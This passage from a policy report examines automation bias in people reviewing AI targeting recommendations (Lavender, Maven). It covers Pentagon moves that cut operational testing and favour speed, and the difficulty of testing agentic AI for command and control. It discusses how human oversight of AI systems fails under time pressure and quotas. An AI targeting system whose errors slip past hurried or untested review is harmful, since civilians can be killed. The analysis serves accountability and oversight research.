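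The face-matching experiment found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, but other results are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on it more when hurried and another in which they relied on it less.

Whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision may explain part of the disagreement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, reviews two experiments that differed in this order. In one, the AI's recommendation came first, and people under time pressure tended to stay with it. In the other, people decided for themselves first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. People in a hurry may keep whichever answer they have first. If so, time pressure would make reviewers more likely to accept targets proposed by systems such as Lavender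 and Maven, which supply them before the review begins.

The pattern is not perfectly consistent. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found marginally more overreliance under time pressure even when people answered before seeing the advice.

### What a reviewer stops

A review is useful only if the reviewer is more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 90% are correct, which is the accuracy the Israeli army reportedly found in a sample of Lavender's names. The rates below are illustrative.

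| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations stopped | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones | 80 | 20 | 90 | 2.4% |
| Hurried: rejects 20% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones | 20 | 80 | 90 | 9.0% |
| Distrustful: rejects 20% of everything at random | 20 | 80 | 180 | 10.0% |

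The careful reviewer rejects more correct recommendations than wrong ones because there are nine times as many correct ones. A commander who sees only the 90 missing good targets might conclude that the review is a waste of time, although it has removed four-fifths of the errors.

The distrustful reviewer stops as many errors as the hurried one, but 10% of the remaining targets are still errors. Algorithm aversion reduces the number of strikes, which may save lives, but it does not by itself make a review effective.

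*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, gives a formula for the errors that get through. If V is the number of recommendations, p the share that are wrong and d the share of errors that reviewers detect, then

undetected errors = V × p × (1 − d)

Reviewers can check every recommendation properly only if the number of recommendations (V) multiplied by the time each one needs (L) is no larger than the total reviewer time available (C). With 500 hours, they can spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations. If the software produces 5,000 and nobody adds reviewers, they have six minutes for each. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and the detection rate falls from 80% to 20%, undetected errors rise twentyfold, from 20 to 400.

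An army could conclude the opposite from its own records. Reviewers catch V × p × d errors, which is 80 out of 1,000 recommendations in the careful review and 100 out of 5,000 in the hurried one. The share they reject falls from 8% to 2%, so the software appears to have improved. An army could measure the real detection rate by adding targets it knows to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

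### Remedies that researchers have tested

A common proposal is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that face-matching performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces the problem. But Holbrook's participants also decided first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed, because deciding first offers little protection when people are guessing.

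*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared showing people the AI's advice alongside the faces with three alternatives: letting them ask for the AI's decision, letting them ask for its rating of how similar the faces were, and showing advice only when the AI disagreed with them. None of the alternatives significantly improved overall performance. People asked for the AI's decision when they were unsure, and were then more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who did not ask avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed correct advice that would have helped.

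There is less direct evidence for forcing people to wait. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, citing an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures to encourage analytical thinking reduced overtrust. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were better at keeping their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Participants chose how long to take, so the result does not show what a compulsory delay would do.

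Telling people how uncertain a system is can also help, at least if they know how to use the information. The West Point cadets responded to a statement about testing, but the young civilians did not. The statement described the system as a whole, so the cadets could not use it to identify which recommendations were likely to be wrong.

Explanations are riskier because a fluent one can make a wrong answer more convincing, whereas a satellite photograph or the original phone record gives a reviewer something to check. In the Israeli experiments, more detail made participants as willing to approve the software's strikes as those based on human intelligence, which is an improvement only if the strikes are justified. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people given explanations written by language models relied on the AI more, mostly when its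 prediction was wrong, and were no more accurate.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. People using an existing display of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

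### From volunteers to war

Mistakes in these experiments do not kill anyone. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests that volunteers may agree with an AI too readily because they have little reason to be careful. If so, these experiments overstate automation bias. But in *Raising the Stakes*, people deferred more to wrong advice when more depended on the decision, although the difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore unclear whether real danger would make officers more independent or more eager for help.

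In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions by military participants, nobody who received a robot's advice reported following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. These reports do not settle how much the advice influenced them, because people can follow advice more than they realize or admit.

The frequency of errors is a clearer difference. Advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong half the time, whereas a fielded targeting system may be wrong a tenth of the time or less. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. After approving hundreds of correct recommendations, an officer may check the next one less carefully. A session of ten or twelve rounds is too short to form that habit, so the West Point cadets' low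 error rate may understate the errors officers would make over months of targeting work.

Real weapons crews have both relied on automation that was wrong and rejected automation that was right. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defense systems contributed to three deaths. An automated aid made an error, and crews usually left the system in its automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the *Vincennes*'s combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. These cases don't show how often either error occurs.

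The experiments also leave out the chain of command. No superior pressed Holbrook's participants to produce more targets, and the West Point cadets had no quota. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army can cause the same errors by ordering its personnel to trust software more than the software's accuracy warrants. They doubt the early reports that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets, and attribute the system's use to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. The commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike also made a decision about risk. Training reviewers to be more skeptical would not have changed either decision.

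## Laws, orders and budgets that made wartime speed normal

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a unit had to show an urgent operational need before the Pentagon would speed up a purchase. Since 2020, American program managers have had fast purchasing routes that require no emergency. In 2025 and 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing and told officials that moving slowly was the greater risk. The official documents are strong evidence of what leaders intended and were willing to fund, but an order or a promise does not show that anyone met the deadline or ran the test.

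### Fast routes that need no emergency

The Pentagon's current purchasing rules, the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, date from 2020 and offer six routes for different kinds of purchase. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes the rules as a response to a long-standing complaint that the old process was too rigid and slow, especially for software. One route is for urgent capabilities, so the wartime exception now has a permanent place in the rules. Another, the middle tier, lets the military services develop and field equipment quickly without much of the traditional process. It had about 110 active programs in February 2026.

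The software acquisition pathway is the required route for programs that consist mainly of software. In the planning phase, a program office writes several strategies, including ones for testing and cybersecurity. In the execution phase, developers plan, code, build and test in short cycles. They release a first usable version and then keep adding to it. The program can also hold a continuing security approval, so it does not have to reapply for every release.

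The pathway therefore requires testing but spreads it over many small releases, which suits a program whose faults are easy to see and fix. To find out whether it also suits AI, Lugo and Davis followed two hypothetical programs through the planning phase. One was a targeting system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. Any gap that appeared only in the first case was probably specific to AI.

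For each planning task, they judged whether the rules gave a program office explicit, partial or no guidance. The rules worked well for short development cycles and general cybersecurity. They gave little or no guidance on training data quality, tracing a result back to a particular model, when to retrain, or what to do when a model's performance declines. For instance, the rules covered data protection and ownership but required no particular labeling standard, so a program office could follow all of them and still train its model on badly labeled images.

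Guidance on AI exists in supplementary documents, but Lugo and Davis found that offices have to interpret it for themselves. This makes the guidance easy to neglect when the schedule is tight, though a careful office could do more than the rules require. Lugo and Davis did not study a real program, and other readers might grade some of the rules differently.

### The cut at the operational test office

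Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, partly because of the M16's failures in Vietnam. The military services run most of the tests. DOT&E checks whether the tests are adequate and reports the results to the Defense Secretary and Congress.

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gave officials seven days to notify the civilians who would lose their jobs and to end all contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. That is about 0.03% of the $1.07 trillion a Senate committee later recommended for defense in 2027.

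Accounts of the office's earlier size vary. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's count of 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defense official's figure of 82 civilians at the time. The order cut the civilian workforce by 63% to 76%, depending on the starting figure.

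The office has since regained some positions. GAO's breakdown by department adds up to 30 civilian positions in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Ten of the 15 added positions were in either cyber assessment or space and strategic warfare.

The number of programs that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had been canceled or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. The workload still rose, from about two programs per civilian position to nearly four in January 2026.

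The action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended. They thought weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The officers had just seen colleagues lose their jobs, and their view is a prediction, not a count of failed weapons. Still, the prediction is plausible. Gorgon Stare, the camera system sent to Afghanistan in 2011, also had serious faults, but commanders could read a tester's list of them.

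Middle-tier programs get the least attention. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), only 15 of the roughly 110 programs were on DOT&E's list. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests and live-fire tests, which measure how well a weapon and its crew survive an attack. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programs.

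GAO acknowledges that the cut streamlined some of DOT&E's processes. But the office was still analyzing its workload in June 2026, a year after the cut and too late for the analysis to inform it.

### The drone order and the AI strategy

The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), Hegseth's order of July 10, applied many of Ukraine's lessons to small drones. It allowed colonels and Navy captains to buy, test and train with drones of up to 55 pounds, and exempted most of these from the usual airworthiness rules. Hegseth wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance" and wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026.

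Six months later, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that extended this reasoning to all software. In it, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy does not estimate either risk or define alignment, which in AI research usually means that a system does what the people responsible for it intend.

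The two documents and a later memo on the Maven Smart System set these deadlines:

| What must happen | Deadline | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Update a small drone's software | Within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check | Drone order |
| Certify a drone's battery | One week | Drone order |
| Answer a request to arm a small drone | 30 days | Drone order |
| Put a new commercial AI model into military use | 30 days after its public release | AI strategy |
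| Demonstrate each of seven leading AI projects to users | Six months | AI strategy |
| Make Maven a permanent program | End of September 2026 | Maven memo |

Under the zero-failure rule, testers with 30 days would need 299 trials without a failure, or about ten a day, to support a claim that a new model fails less than 1% of the time. To support a claim of less than 1 in 10,000, they would need about 1,000 trials a day. Automated tests on stored cases could reach that number, but the cases would have to resemble real use, and somebody would have to know the right answers.

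The drone order also calls for engineers to collect data every day to retrain models every night. A cybersecurity check can detect a tampered update, but it can't establish that the drone is still as accurate after retraining. Lugo and Davis found that the software pathway gives little guidance on this problem.

In the AI strategy, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". This could mean removing obstacles that slow testers down, or that testing is itself an obstacle. The rest of the sentence, about "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", favors the second reading.

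A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by law. The law requires an initial operational test for major programs, so the board cannot waive that test. Most of the AI guidance that Lugo and Davis found in supplementary documents is not set by law, and officials must also bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy. AI-specific rules may therefore be the easiest to drop.

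Incentives also favor speed. Under the drone order, superiors rate contracting officers and program executives on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness. The AI strategy calls for monthly reports on how fast its leading projects deploy their systems, but it bases future funding mainly on how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect the mission. Neither document includes a measure of how often a system is wrong. A tool that many officers quickly adopt could do well on most of these measures even if its advice was poor.

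The drone order has some safeguards. Large purchases come after testing, and an official list of approved drones is to include user ratings and results from tests and training. The services must also set up teams that practice defeating their own drones. These safeguards may be enough for a cheap drone that fails visibly. But the AI strategy applies the same haste to software that helps choose targets, where mistakes are harder to notice and can kill civilians.

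### Maven becomes permanent

On March 9, 2026, nine days after the strike on the school in Minab, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, a permanent program with its own line in the defense budget. The Pentagon has not published the memo, but DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes from a copy. Feinberg wrote that the change would provide stable funding for "deliberate, sustained development". DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline for carrying out the order as the end of the fiscal year in September.

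The order confirmed the military's existing dependence on Maven. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command was using the system by then. The Pentagon had signed a contract with Palantir for up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later.

Permanent status as a program of record could make Maven safer. Emelia Probasco of the research center CSET told DefenseScoop that the services had not set up formal training for Maven because it lacked that status. Officers who take a formal course may be less likely to trust the system too much. Probasco also thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and that more structure might now slow its improvement.

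The memo also moved oversight of the software from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, to an office under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. That officer is also responsible for spreading AI through the military quickly. An independent tester would have less reason to overlook a fault that threatened a deadline, though one person can do both jobs well.

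That official, Cameron Stanley, described Maven's performance to a House subcommittee in May 2026. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) wrote that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks. He wrote that the question was no longer whether the approach worked but how to extend it to more than three million users. The statement has figures for targets, users and data, but none for errors, and it does not mention Minab. It is good evidence that Maven made planning faster and that its managers count this as success, but it does not show how many of the targets were correct.

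### Agent Network and its promise of testing

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, one of the seven projects in the AI strategy. Its AI agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding, and says the agents will not select or strike targets on their own.

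The announcement does not specify who will test the agents, what standard they must meet or what happens if they fail. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concern about how to govern such agents. The promise that commanders will make every decision does not ensure careful review, since Israeli officers also made every decision while reportedly checking only that a suspect was a man.

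Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) open *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* with the example of Agent Network and ask what current tests can establish about such a system. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They argue that confidence in a system requires a claim about it, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in real use. The argument is the weakest of the three for AI agents.

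They found that established tests depend on four kinds of assumption, all of which AI agents weaken:

- Testers can describe the system's possible behavior well enough for a sample to represent it. But an agent chooses which sources to search and which tools to use, so it may do things in the field that no test covered.
- The system stays the same after the test. But an agent that remembers earlier work can behave differently a week later, even if nobody has updated it.
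- Tests of the parts reveal how the whole will behave. But agents that work well separately may produce conflicting plans together.
- A person can supervise the system. But several fast agents may leave an operator little time to understand a mistake and stop it.

Long chains of steps add to the difficulty. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task needs 20 correct steps, it completes the task only about 82% of the time. A test of single steps would make the agent look much more reliable than it is on the full task.

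Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods do not support a broad claim that such a system is reliable. They think testers could support narrower claims if the methods for doing so mature. Testers might show that an agent works on one type of mission within stated limits. They might check each step the agent takes as well as its final answer, which could reveal that a correct-looking recommendation came from a ten-year-old record. They might also confirm that built-in rules block certain actions, and measure how much results vary when an agent repeats the same task.

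Some evidence can come only from real use, so Richard and colleagues want fielding an agent to be a continuing decision. Test results would have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, an agent approved to search for missile launchers in one region would need new evidence before it searched for command posts in another.

The paper does not assess whether people can supervise the agents effectively, because that requires experiments with human operators. The Pentagon's main assurance about Agent Network is that commanders remain in charge, so this is the most important claim still to be tested. Because the paper relies on public documents and interviews, it also cannot rule out that classified programs have better methods.

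### Haste before the war starts

The main argument for all these changes is that an army must start learning before a war begins. Marines waited about two years for the first MRAPs, partly because the Pentagon had not bought such vehicles in peacetime. Issuing equipment early in peacetime also lets troops find its faults in training, before their lives depend on it, an advantage that an army already at war does not have.

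But training reveals only the faults it can reproduce. Skydio's X2 drone met American requirements and then failed under Russian jamming. The drone order addresses this problem by calling for exercises in which units fight each other with drones. Exercises are less useful for finding errors in target recommendations because the targets are usually known in advance. An exercise is unlikely to reveal, for example, that a database still lists a school as part of a naval base.

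The second argument is competition with other countries. Hegseth pointed out that America's adversaries make millions of cheap drones each year, and Stanley cited estimates that China has invested $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing power behind AI. These figures support buying more and building faster, but they do not by themselves support testing less. Testing becomes more valuable as production grows, because finding a fault in one drone before mass production may keep it out of a million others.

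Officials also argue that software is easy to correct. In the AI strategy, Hegseth wanted feedback "within days not years" and updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Ukrainian drone crews send such feedback because combat tests their equipment every day, but American units in peacetime have much less to send. Seven weeks before the war with Iran began, Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", so they were to accept wartime risks before they had feedback from combat.

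Speed and testing can also be compatible. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies to deliver weapons faster. Among other practices, it favors involving testers from the start of a program, so that they find faults while changes are still cheap. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven recommendations, partly with five and not at all with one. By August 2026 it had acted on none of them, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

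### Congress pulls both ways

Congress responded to the staff cut with Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Defense Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties and to pay for outside analysts. In their August letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that GAO's audit showed the Pentagon was not meeting these requirements. They urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and asked for the analysis behind the claimed savings.

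They also objected that the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website by July 31. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always intended the public to see it. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that lawmakers were still demanding answers at the end of August. Without these reports, outsiders will find it much harder to learn whether weapons are reaching troops with known faults.

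The authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 could restore some oversight. The House version has a section on deputy directors of operational testing, according to the contents list on the legislative site Bill Sponsor. Hegseth's cut eliminated the senior executives who held those posts. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft would create regional test hubs and a national list of government, university and company test sites, which could speed up testing without making it less thorough.

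Disagreement about the war with Iran delayed the bill. The House passed it 216 to 212 on July 22, and most Democrats voted against it because of the war, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier for the same reason. In September POGO expected the two chambers to begin negotiating a joint text. On October 6 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both chambers' armed services committees.

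Many members of Congress also want more speed. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the military for being slow to buy new technology and apply the lessons of recent wars. It recommends about $92 billion more than the administration requested for priorities that include munitions and drones. If Congress approves that money without enlarging the test office, each remaining tester will have still more weapons to oversee.
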